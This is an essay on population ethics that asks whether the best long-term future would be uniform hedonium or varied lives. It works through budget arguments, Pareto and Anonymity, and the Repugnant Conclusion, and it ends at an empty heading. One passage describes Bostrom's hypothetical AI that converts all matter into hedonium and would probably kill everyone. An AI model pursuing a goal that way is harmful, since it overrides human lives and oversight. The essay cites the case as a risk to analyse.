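# Should the best future be uniform or varied? Hedonium, complexity and the value of variety

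## The question and four possible futures

Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One dispute in the field is about how a long-lived civilisation should use the enormous resources it might one day control. Some theories of value imply that the best future would contain a single kind of good thing, perhaps one very pleasant experience, repeated as often as matter and energy allow. Critics reply that such a future would lack most of what is worth having, but they disagree about whether it would lack complex lives, variety, or goods other than pleasure.

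Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. A tiled future is one made almost entirely of copies of one thing, or of a few things. The standard example is a universe full of hedonium.

*The Saturation View* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the dispute with two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike. Homogeneity has the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety and lives the same life. Most standard theories rank Homogeneity higher because everyone in it is as well off as that individual. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and writes that a future with one life repeated endlessly "feels impoverished".

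### From an old puzzle to a possible choice

Philosophers considered a version of this question long before computers. MacAskill cites the principle of plenitude, the idea that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would want many forms of worthwhile life to exist, not only the best one. He traces it to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. Human societies have never faced the choice between uniformity and variety in isolation. MacAskill observes that when institutions have tried to enforce uniformity, they have tended to lower welfare too, so one could oppose them without deciding whether variety matters in itself. Human psychology also complicates this choice, because boredom and tolerance steadily reduce the delight people take in a repeated pleasure, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out.

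Digital minds could remove these obstacles. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes brain simulations as well as AI systems. A designer could search for the kind of mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of computing power, and could leave out boredom, so that the millionth repetition of a pleasure would feel as good as the first. Software can be copied exactly, and the number of copies would depend only on the supply of hardware and energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could support either one human life for a month or ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, not counting any gains from making the digital minds happier or faster.

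Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% probability that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 50% probability by 2050. Participants were also asked to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040. Their median estimates then implied that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds likely or important. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that informed people take the prospect seriously than evidence for any particular date.

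### Basic terms

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It differs from a theory of what people ought to do. Someone can believe that the outcome is better if five patients survive than if only one does, and still deny that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. A farmer who plants six strains of wheat so that no single blight can destroy the harvest values variety instrumentally. Someone who thinks the loss of a useless strain makes the world worse, even if nobody ever misses it, values variety intrinsically. The dispute over tiled futures is about intrinsic value, because everyone can agree that variety helps a civilisation explore and learn. A believer in uniformity can recommend keeping variety until the exploring is finished.

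Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for someone. A toothache lowers a child's welfare even if it affects nobody else. Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. According to hedonism, a man whose friends secretly despise him is no worse off for it if he never finds out and his days feel the same. Preference theories instead hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Shulman and Bostrom note that an engineer could make this very easy to achieve by building a mind whose wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life go better, and that their value doesn't depend entirely on how the person feels about them.

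A value-bearer is the basic unit to which a theory assigns value. An evening at a concert counts as one or more units if experiences are the value-bearers, but matters only through its contribution to the listener's life if whole lives are. MacAskill leans towards experiences and similar events but leaves the matter open, and the choice will affect how much variety a world contains.

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them. It ranks three people at welfare level 8 and four people at level 6 as equally good, since both groups sum to 24. The view needs a separate account of what welfare is. Hedonism is one such account, but it leaves open how to combine the welfare of different people. Together, the two views imply that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain.

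### Hedonium and utilitronium

The encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the word to Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Knutsson (2017), in a critical reply to that essay, reports that Shulman had in mind computing hardware optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy. Shulman also named the opposite, "dolorium", hardware optimised for the most pain. Knutsson adds that optimised hardware need not produce intense pleasure, because a hedonist who sums pleasure would want the largest total, which many mild pleasures might supply. Knutsson also doubts that pleasure comes in units that anyone could count per joule, though nearly all discussion of hedonium assumes it does.

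Bostrom (2014) brought the word "hedonium" to a wider public in *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of AI systems far more capable than humans. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. The AI first turns matter into "computronium", which is organised for the most efficient computation, and then runs euphoric digital minds on it. To save resources, it leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require, which might include memory, perception and language. It might also simulate the remaining processes coarsely, replace frequent computations with a stored table of answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom adds that these shortcuts preserve pleasure according to the AI's own definition, which could be wrong.

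"Utilitronium" is an older and broader word than "hedonium". A user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, created an entry for it on 7 June 2010 and remarked that the idea was already in the site's comments (LessWrong 2010, edit history). Utilitronium is matter optimised for whatever is valuable according to a given agent or theory. For an AI whose only goal is paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, and it need not be conscious. For a hedonistic utilitarian it is hedonium, which LessWrong contributors also called "orgasmium". Usage has never been strict. In Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce takes utilitronium to be matter and energy optimised for raw bliss, which makes it the same thing as hedonium. The "shockwave" in his title is the supposed duty to send out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light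 and convert everything that the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves within reach.

Bostrom does not want this outcome, even if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Human brains are an inefficient source of pleasure, so an AI that converted everything into hedonium would probably kill everyone. Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. Häggström shares this preference but doubts that a person who acts on it gives morality much weight. Sparing the Milky Way might mean that it holds 10²⁴ flourishing beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Their exchange is mostly about how much people may keep for themselves once they know which outcome is best. The question of which outcome is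 best comes first, and it is easier to think about if we assume that no one has to be killed to reach any of them.

### Four futures with equal resources

Suppose a civilisation has met all its obligations to those already alive and has a large stock of matter and energy left over. It can use the whole stock to bring about one of four futures.

- Uniform Bliss consists of copies of one simple pleasure, for instance a feeling of warmth in a mind with no memories and no thoughts.
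- Copied Lives consists of copies of one excellent, rich life. Every copy learns the same things, loves the same people and finishes the same work. Since friendship takes at least two, the unit that the civilisation copies may have to be a small group.
- Varied Pleasures consists of many kinds of simple pleasure: warmth, sweetness, relief, the pleasure of a single chord, and a great many that no human has felt. None of them belongs to a longer life.
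- Varied Lives consists of many kinds of excellent, rich life, with different characters, interests, bodies and achievements.

Futures with equal resources can differ in both the number of units they contain and their total welfare. If a rich life takes a million times as much computing power as a moment of warmth, Uniform Bliss will contain a million times as many units as Copied Lives. MacAskill's pair of worlds, by contrast, holds the number of individuals fixed. Welfare can differ because a civilisation that uses its resources for variety may have to accept some units that yield less welfare than the best one would with the same resources.

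### Three claims that people run together

Someone who finds Uniform Bliss a poor future might have any of three claims in mind. The first is that a good value-bearer must be complex, meaning that it has a rich internal structure. The second is that a good world must be varied, meaning that its value-bearers differ from one another. The third is value pluralism, the view that several kinds of thing have intrinsic value. None of these claims entails either of the others. Three small theories prove this, since each accepts a different one of these claims and no other.

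Suppose first that only understanding has value, that only a complex mind can understand anything, and that every instance of understanding counts in full however many others there are. On this theory, value requires complexity, but understanding is the only good, and the understanding of a trillion copies of the same brilliant mathematician would all count in full.

Suppose that only pleasure has value, but that each further copy of the same pleasure adds less than the one before. This theory favours variety without requiring complexity or a second kind of good. The Saturation View, an axiology that MacAskill is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, similarly holds that additional near-copies add less and less value, so it too lets one value variety while caring only about welfare.

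Finally, suppose that pleasure and satisfied desire both have value, and that each adds up. Imagine a tiny mind that feels a warm glow and wants only that somebody press a particular red button at least once. (The button is Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that is trivially easy to satisfy.) A single press satisfies the desire of every copy. Although this theory is pluralist, the best future according to it could well be an endless array of these minds, which are neither complex nor varied.

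Writers on AI have often assumed without argument that if values are complex, the best future must be varied. The entry *Utilitronium* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, concludes from the complexity of values that "no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility". That holds for some complex values, but the red-button theory shows that a plurality of goods does not guarantee it. The word "complexity" adds to the confusion. In *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, it refers to the length of the shortest description of what humans value. The article's example is a list of goods by the philosopher William Frankena, which it holds to be too rich for one page of computer code. This sense is closer to pluralism than to complexity as used here, since a theory with a very long description might still imply that the best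 future consists of copies of one thing.

The table shows which future has the feature that each claim picks out. A claim favours the futures with a "yes" in its column.

| Future | Complex units? | Varied world? | Several kinds of good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bliss | No | No | No |
| Copied Lives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Varied Pleasures | No | Yes | No |
| Varied Lives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for variety in Copied Lives assumes that whole lives are what bear value. If experiences bear value instead, Copied Lives has as many kinds of value-bearer as its one life has kinds of experience, which could be thousands. It is then much more varied than Uniform Bliss, though still far less varied than Varied Lives. The last column depends on which goods a pluralist recognises. If they are the familiar ones of knowledge, friendship and achievement, only the futures made of lives contain several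 goods. A pluralist who counts variety itself as a good will also see something of value in Varied Pleasures.

The claims also vary in strength. A person who thinks that a world without variety is worthless will reject Uniform Bliss however much pleasure it contains. MacAskill's milder principle is that variety makes a world better "other things equal". Someone who accepts only this could still choose Uniform Bliss if it contained enough extra pleasure.

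Since Varied Lives has every feature in the table, preferring it to Uniform Bliss reveals little about a person's reasons. The two mixed futures are more informative. Someone who thinks Copied Lives is nearly as good as Varied Lives was probably objecting to the simplicity of Uniform Bliss, or to its single good. Someone who finds Copied Lives almost as bleak as Uniform Bliss was objecting to the repetition. None of the three claims supports Uniform Bliss. The case for it combines the total view, hedonism and a guess about engineering, that the pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce is a simple one. If value adds up, every unit of resources should go to whatever yields the most value.

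## Why adding up value favours copies of one thing

The reasoning behind a tiled future resembles a household budget. A civilisation has R units of resources and can build several types of value-bearer. One value-bearer of type i has welfare wᵢ and costs cᵢ, and the civilisation builds nᵢ of them. If the value of the future is the sum of the welfare in it, the task is to choose the numbers that maximise

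V = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

without spending more than R:

n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + … ≤ R.

Type i receives nᵢcᵢ units of resources, and each unit yields wᵢ/cᵢ units of welfare. This ratio is all the civilisation needs to know about a type. Call the highest available ratio r. No unit of resources can yield more than r, so no plan can yield more than r × R. Giving all the resources to the type with the highest ratio yields exactly r × R, and each unit given to another type reduces the total by the difference between the two ratios.

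Some invented numbers show how this applies to the four futures. Let R be one trillion units of resources. A moment of warmth uses 1 unit and has welfare 1. Other simple pleasures use the same amount, but their average welfare is 0.9. The best rich life uses a million units and has welfare 500,000, while other rich lives use the same amount and average 450,000.

| Future | Number of value-bearers | Welfare per unit of resources | Total welfare |
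|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bliss | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Varied Pleasures | 1 trillion | 0.9 | 900 billion |
| Copied Lives | 1 million | 0.5 | 500 billion |
| Varied Lives | 1 million | 0.45 | 450 billion |

If the best rich life had welfare 2 million instead, Copied Lives would contain 2 trillion units of welfare and rank first. So the derivation favours copying, but it favours simple things only if they need fewer resources per unit of welfare than complex ones.

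Variety may also reduce total value very little. If the second-best type is 99.9% as efficient as the best, devoting half of all resources to it lowers the total by only 0.05%. If two types tie, any mixture of them is as good as copies of either. MacAskill's draft for Forethought therefore claims only that, with a fixed pot of resources, no population is better than one composed only of replicas of a few beings. Someone who adds up value has no reason to accept a smaller total for the sake of variety.

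### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that value adds up, so the trillionth moment of warmth contributes as much as the first. It also assumes that resource use is linear, so a million copies need a million times the resources of one. Finally, it assumes that a value-bearer's welfare depends only on what is inside it.

The derivation does not assume that welfare is pleasure. Someone who thinks that welfare consists of satisfied preferences, or of knowledge and friendship, can replace w with a different number. If they still add the numbers up, the best plan is still to copy whatever has the highest ratio.

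Real resource requirements are never perfectly linear, but small departures make little difference. Suppose one type uses 7 units of resources and has welfare 8, another uses 3 units and has welfare 3, and 10 units are available. The first type has more welfare per unit, but the best plan is one of each, for a total welfare of 11. With 10 million units, the best plan contains 1,428,571 of the first type and one of the second, which uses the remaining 3 units.

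A second scarce resource can also justify some mixing. Suppose the civilisation has 300 units of energy and 300 units of a rare metal. One type of mind needs 1 unit of energy and 2 of metal, another needs 2 of energy and 1 of metal, and each mind has welfare 3. Building only one type exhausts one resource after 150 minds, for a total of 450. Building 100 of each gives 600. But if each mind of a given type uses the same resources however many are built, the best plan never needs more types than there are scarce resources, so a civilisation short of five things needs at most five types. Resource limits would justify great variety only if each additional mind of a type needed more resources than the last, as wheat does once farmers have planted the best soil. Software tends to be the opposite, because designing a mind takes effort once and copying it takes little, so each extra type adds design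 work.

The assumption about what is inside the value-bearer is easier to deny, since friendship seems to require another person. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft observed that, if so, a civilisation might be unable to copy just the happiest person but could still copy whole communities.

### An argument without addition or costs

One might hope to avoid the result by giving up addition, for example by caring about average welfare instead of total welfare. MacAskill has another argument that closes off most such moves. It needs only two principles:

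- **Pareto.** Suppose that the same value-bearers exist in two worlds. If one of the worlds is better for at least one of them and worse for none, it is the better world.
- **Anonymity.** Two worlds have equal value whenever each level of welfare has as many value-bearers in one as in the other, no matter who they are.

A small version of MacAskill's Variety contains a gardener at welfare level 8, a composer at 9 and an explorer at 10. If the gardener and the composer were raised to level 10 while remaining a gardener and a composer, two people would gain and nobody would lose, so by Pareto the raised world is better than Variety. Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the explorer, also has three individuals at level 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the raised world. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

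Most standard axiologies satisfy both principles, and they favour the copies for different reasons. The table includes a critical-level view, which subtracts a threshold, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so adding a person below the threshold makes the world worse.

| What the axiology looks at | Variety (8, 9, 10) | Homogeneity (10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 27 | 30 |
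| Average welfare | 9 | 10 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap between best-off and worst-off | 2 | 0 |

The last row is included because egalitarians have to admit that Homogeneity is perfectly equal, as Forethought points out in its summary. MacAskill traces the common verdict to formal welfarism, the assumption that how good a world is depends only on welfare levels. A formal welfarist cannot count the differences between a gardener and a composer in a world's favour, and can at most call Variety and Homogeneity incomparable.

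The step that uses Pareto works only if a value-bearer's welfare can rise while it remains the same value-bearer. That seems possible for people, since the gardener could enjoy the same garden more. It is less clear for experiences, because a more pleasant experience may be a different experience. The argument is therefore more secure if whole lives are the value-bearers.

It also proves less than the budget argument does. Variety and Homogeneity contain the same number of individuals, so comparing them bears on the choice between Varied Lives and Copied Lives but doesn't settle whether either is better than Uniform Bliss. Also, not all the axiologies in the table favour filling the universe. Someone who cares only about average welfare has no reason to make a second copy of the best possible mind, or to object to a trillion copies.

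MacAskill's argument is also limited because Pareto and Anonymity can conflict when the population is infinite. Suppose each person is assigned a different integer, with everyone who has a positive number at level 1 and everyone else at level 0. Now raise person 0 to level 1. Pareto implies that the world has improved. But there are infinitely many people at each level both before and after the change, so Anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), which credits the discovery of this conflict to Van Liedekerke in 1995, replaces Anonymity with a weaker principle: rearranging the people in two worlds in the same way does not change how the worlds compare. MacAskill's argument still works for any finite future, and a finite stock of matter and energy can support only a finite one.

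### Views that add up value only in large worlds

Some philosophers think that extra people make a small world better but add less and less value as the population grows. On these variable value views, a world's value depends on both its average welfare and its size, but in very large worlds it depends mostly on the average. These views seem to offer a way to stop adding up value before the totals become absurd.

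*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that this way out can fail if there is already a large background population, perhaps of past people or distant aliens. If the average welfare of that population is c, then as the population grows, a variable value view comes to rank additions to it as a critical-level view would, with c as the critical level.

Even the average view ranks additions to a very large population by a sum. If a civilisation adds m people at welfare level w to n people whose average is c, the overall average rises by m(w − c)/(n + m). When n is much larger than m, this is almost exactly m(w − c)/n. Since n is the same whatever the civilisation adds, the best addition is the one with the largest m(w − c), which is the sum of the differences between each added person's welfare and c.

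Suppose the background is a million people at level 5, and we can add either 100 people at level 7 or 300 people at level 6. Without the background, adding the 100 is better on the average view. With the background included, adding the 300 is better, because it raises the average by about 0.0003, while adding the 100 raises it by about 0.0002. The budget argument then applies again, with (w − c) in place of w. However, the proof requires a background much larger than whatever the civilisation adds, so it gives no reason to expect the same ranking if the new minds would outnumber everyone else who ever exists.

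### How happy the copies would be

Neither argument implies that the copies would be ecstatic, since, as Knutsson noted, the largest sum of pleasure might come from many mild experiences.

In the blog post *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Trammell (2019) argues that robots trying to maximise total welfare would do better to leave each planet with mediocre experiences and use the saved resources on other planets than to perfect one planet before starting on the next. The argument assumes that the costs of creating experiences are convex, which means that each further improvement takes more resources than the one before.

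A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Trammell's own, makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that each mind has a fixed cost F, the price of having the mind at all, and a running cost of w², the price of keeping it at welfare level w. Then

welfare per unit of resources = w / (F + w²).

Raising w increases this ratio as long as w² is less than F and lowers it afterwards, so the best level is w = √F. At that level, running a mind takes as many resources as the fixed amount needed for its body. A milder mind would produce too little pleasure for the resources its body takes, while the extra resources needed to make a mind happier would do more good if the civilisation used them to start new minds. The table shows the best plans for a trillion units of resources.

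| Fixed cost F | Best welfare level | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 trillion | 5 trillion |

When starting a mind takes few resources, the best plan is to make vast numbers of very mild minds. With F at 0.01, the civilisation could instead build about 10 billion minds at level 10, each using 100.01 units of resources. Their total welfare would be about 100 billion, one-fiftieth of what the mild minds would provide.

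These results depend heavily on how steeply the running cost rises with w. If it is w¹·¹ instead of w², a fixed cost of 100 makes the best level about 534 instead of 10. If the running cost is simply proportional to w, there is no best level, because every increase in w spreads the fixed cost over more welfare. The best plan then puts all the resources into one mind. That mind would be a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, an imaginary creature that always gains more happiness from resources than other people lose by giving them up. Whether the best future contains one extremely happy mind or trillions of mildly contented ones therefore depends on how the running cost rises with welfare, which nobody has measured.

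Trammell also notes that robots with limited time would aim for a higher welfare level. Each new site takes longer to reach than the last, so improving the sites they already hold gradually becomes a better use of effort than expanding. This resembles a rise in F in the formula. As F goes from 0.01 to 100, the best welfare level rises from 0.1 to 10.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Trammell's title presumably alludes to the potatoes in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) describes an enormous population, Z, whose members never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". Each life contains very little happiness, but Z still contains the greatest total, just as the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

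The total view implies that Z is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called the general claim the Repugnant Conclusion. In his original 1984 version, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion, and any number above ten trillion people at level 0.1 exceeds it.

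Parfit did not think anyone would face this choice, because with the world's limited resources the greatest sum of happiness could not in fact come from barely worthwhile lives. But he considered this "merely technically impossible", and thought a few added assumptions about resources would make the case usable as a test. Convex costs and minds that need few resources are assumptions of that kind. In the example with F at 0.01, the same trillion units of resources can support either ten billion minds at level 10 or fifty trillion at level 0.1, and the total view favours the second option.

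Parfit distinguishes two ways for a life to be barely worth living. It can be painless but drab, like the lives in Z, or it can contain ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies. A civilisation that maximised pleasure minus pain would have little reason to create lives of the second kind, because their agonies would lower the total. It also wouldn't need to copy human lives. According to Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance*, the total view seems to imply that ten billion flourishing humans are worse than some much larger number of simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. That population is close to Uniform Bliss.

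The Repugnant Conclusion and the case for copies are different claims. The people in Z could all enjoy different drab pleasures, and the copies could all be of a superb life. A critical-level view rules out barely worthwhile minds but still favours copies. With a critical level of 5, the civilisation should maximise (w − 5)/(F + w²), and the best value of w becomes 5 + √(25 + F). If F is 0.01, that is about 10 instead of 0.1, so the best plan is to fill the universe with copies of a much happier mind.

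### What counts as an efficient unit

All these calculations treat w as a number that an engineer could look up. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks whether extremely efficient hardware, capable of running emulations of animal nervous systems, could produce as much pleasure per unit of energy as pain. Shulman expects by default that it could, on grounds of symmetry. Knutsson, who doubts that pleasure comes in countable units, compares this to asking whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride. To answer that, we would first have to define a unit of fear and a unit of pride.

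Which pleasure is the most efficient can depend on the unit used to measure it, so Knutsson's objection affects the answer, while symmetry between pleasure and pain does not. One proposal defines a unit of pleasure as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change that the subject can detect. Suppose one machine produces a faint glow of pleasure with a hundred detectable steps, and another uses the same energy to produce rapture with only twenty. Counted in steps, the glow is five times as efficient, but someone who measured pleasure by what people would give up to have it might well rank the rapture higher. Knutsson suspects that some people would see hardware optimised for noticeable differences as cheating, since it need not feel more pleasure than a human does in the morally relevant sense.

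The denominator is also uncertain. Knutsson observes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware and software, and does not specify whether "optimised" means the best that physics allows or the best that someone is likely to build. A type of mind that runs on almost no energy could still be a poor choice if finding it took vast resources. These uncertainties don't refute the budget argument, which needs only some scale of welfare and some measure of resources used. But believers in tiling could agree on every principle and still disagree completely about what to copy.

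### Ways of escape

Rejecting hedonism changes the thing that the civilisation copies, and so does adding a critical level. To avoid a future of copies, or at least to avoid ranking it first, one has to give up something more specific:

- Someone who thinks that near-copies add less and less gives up the assumption that value adds up. MacAskill takes this route, and accepts that Pareto and Anonymity then hold only between worlds with the same variety.
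- Someone who thinks that a whole can be worth more than its parts also gives up adding the value of the parts. If the wholes themselves add up, the best future may consist of copies of the best whole.
- Someone who thinks that a thousand exact copies of an experience amount to one experience denies that each copy is a further value-bearer. Copies that differ in some trivial detail would still count separately.
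- Someone who thinks that relationships are part of welfare gives up the assumption that welfare depends only on what is inside the individual, and may have to accept copies of a larger unit.
- Someone who expects each type of mind to become more expensive as it becomes more common gives up linear costs. That person has a reason to build a varied future, but no reason to think variety good in itself.
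- Someone who refuses to compare populations made up of different people gives up Anonymity. This avoids the conclusion that Homogeneity is better than Variety, but also rules out saying that Variety is better.
- Someone who cares about average welfare gives up addition but keeps Pareto and Anonymity, and so must still prefer Homogeneity to Variety.

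## The case that uniform bliss would be best

According to the budget argument, a civilisation should copy whatever yields the most welfare per unit of resources. Uniform Bliss could be that thing mainly if welfare consists of pleasure alone. Few people find that future attractive, so a hedonist has to argue that only pleasure matters and explain why so many people recoil from the result.

### Why only pleasure might matter

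Someone who burns a hand on a stove needs no argument to know that the pain is bad. Hedonists think we know that pleasure is good in the same direct way, by feeling it. Beliefs about the value of achievement, art or wilderness come from upbringing and reflection, and thoughtful people disagree widely about them. A cautious person might therefore be much surer about the value of pleasure than about the value of anything else. But this supports only the claim that pleasure is good, not the claim that nothing else is.

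The hedonist therefore also needs to explain why complexity and variety seem valuable, usually by saying that they please us. Complex activities absorb people and changes refresh them, so we come to value both for their own sake, as a miser does money. Many people would choose five minutes each of two songs over ten minutes of one, even if the total pleasure were the same. But if the first song gives a steady 10 units of pleasure a minute, and the second gives 8 plus 2 because it is a change, then treating the change as a further advantage counts it twice. The hedonist suspects that we make a similar mistake about Uniform Bliss. We find it tedious to picture ourselves inspecting a trillion identical minds, although none of those minds feels any tedium.

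A related argument is that uniformity makes nobody worse off. No mind in Uniform Bliss misses having friends or knows that it has copies. If welfare is truly the same in a varied world, the variety benefits nobody. However, an empty galaxy also contains nobody who lacks anything. A believer in tiling who thinks that filling it with bliss would be an improvement already accepts that one world can be better than another even though the worse one harms no one. The hedonist can instead rely on a narrower principle, that everything good must be good in somebody's life, which allows bliss to count as good but excludes variety between lives. But a person who values variety for its own sake rejects that principle, so the hedonist needs an independent reason to believe it.

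Simplicity is another attraction of hedonism. A pluralist who values both pleasure and knowledge has to decide how much pleasure a mathematical discovery is worth, and any exchange rate looks arbitrary. A hedonist needs no such rate, but still has to put pleasure and pain on one scale, which Knutsson doubts is possible. In the essay excerpted by Qualia Computing, Pearce suggests that classical utilitarianism may offer the only credible way to fit value into a scientific picture of the world. But simplicity counts in a theory's favour only if the theory leaves nothing out, and critics think hedonism leaves out a great deal.

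Hedonists can also argue that their theory is less parochial. Friendship, status and achievement are roughly what we would expect a social primate to value, and intelligent octopuses, whose ancestors lived alone, might not count friendship as a good. Pleasure seems less tied to one species. But evolution shaped our liking for pleasure too, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the other goods, it also discredits pleasure. To explain why pleasure is an exception, hedonists have to return to the claim that we know its goodness directly.

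### Pearce on why utilitronium leaves people cold

Pearce tries to explain why utilitronium is unpopular. One reason he gives is that if a person's matter became utilitronium, the resulting bliss would intuitively not be theirs, because their memories, values and preferences would be gone. He also notes that orgasmic bliss lacks what philosophers call an intentional object. A mother's delight is about her child, whereas the bliss of utilitronium wouldn't be about anything. Pearce thinks the prospect can motivate only a rare "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity and elegance.

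Pearce is not convinced that these reactions should count. People rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone should want a far more intense ecstasy to stop if it were available indefinitely. He also questions whether the idea of an enduring self makes sense. The comparison with sex is not decisive, because people who briefly lose themselves expect to come back. And someone's wish to stay in a state may show only how compelling it is, as with some drugs.

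Loss of self is a weak objection to Uniform Bliss because the civilisation in the running example builds its future from spare matter, so nobody has to give up a self. I might refuse to have my brain rebuilt into a cheerful stranger's and still not think it bad that cheerful strangers exist.

Pearce himself recommends working towards "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", at least for the foreseeable future. In such a life everything would feel good, some things more than others, and even the low points could feel better than the best humans can now feel. These differences would guide behaviour, as pain and disappointment do today. A pianist might enjoy every performance but enjoy the good ones more, and so keep improving. Uniform reward would remove this guidance, and Pearce considers it incompatible with intelligence and critical insight. He also expects selection pressure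 against minds in permanent ecstasy, whereas minds with gradients could sustain themselves and look after the universe.

These are good but instrumental reasons to keep some minds alert. A hedonist could keep a few caretakers on gradients of bliss and use everything else for hedonium, and Pearce suggests a similar compromise. His practical case therefore gives no reason to think that a moment of uniform bliss is worth less than an equally pleasant moment in a richer mind.

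### Molluscs and oysters

Philosophers have argued about minds like those in Uniform Bliss for more than two thousand years, usually with shellfish as the example. In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus defends pleasure as the good and says that a whole life of the greatest pleasures would leave him needing nothing. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, judgement or the ability to reason about the future. Protarchus would be unable to remember past pleasure, expect more, or even judge that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc. Protarchus has no answer, and they agree that a life with both pleasure and intelligence is better than a life with only one.

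A hedonist can reply that Protarchus is giving up the pleasures of memory and anticipation, which should be counted like any others, and that he loses nothing that matters if the mollusc's pleasure is great enough to make up for them. Plato's example also raises the harder question of whether a feeling must be noticed in some way to be pleasant. If it must, hedonium needs whatever machinery does the noticing, and the mind that produces pleasure with the fewest resources could turn out to be more complicated than Bostrom's stripped-down ones.

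In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million-year life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an oyster-like life that has hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. If each hour of the oyster-like life has some positive value, and the hours add up, then that life will be more valuable once it lasts long enough. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant and thought they would be mistaken. He counted knowledge, virtue and love as goods alongside pleasure, so his argument shows that even pluralists who add up value must prefer Uniform Bliss if the available resources can produce enough of it.

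John Stuart Mill tried to block such trades while remaining a hedonist. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. On his test, one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who have experienced both would not give it up for any amount of the other they are capable of experiencing. So no amount of warmth in an empty mind need equal the pleasures of thought and imagination.

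Critics have long argued that Mill faces a dilemma. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, a large enough amount of the lower ones should outweigh them. If they are better for some other reason, something besides pleasure matters. Mill's test is also hard to apply to hedonium, because no human judge has experienced it and it could not judge anything itself. Even if Mill is right, his view would support Copied Lives, or perhaps endless copies of one superb hour of thought, as readily as variety.

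Roger Crisp revived the example of a shellfish's life in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77, and the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster's life can be as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.01, Haydn's total is 7,700, which the oyster passes after 770,000 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lived.

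Their choice may not be reliable, because nobody can really imagine the difference between a million years and a billion. The case also differs from Uniform Bliss because one creature lives the whole long, dull life, whereas the minds in Uniform Bliss might each exist for only a moment. A hedonist may add that hedonium, unlike the oyster, would be ecstatic. That reply fails if the plan with the largest total consists of minds that feel only very mild pleasure, because the oyster's life is then a fair example of what the hedonist recommends.

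### Nozick's machine

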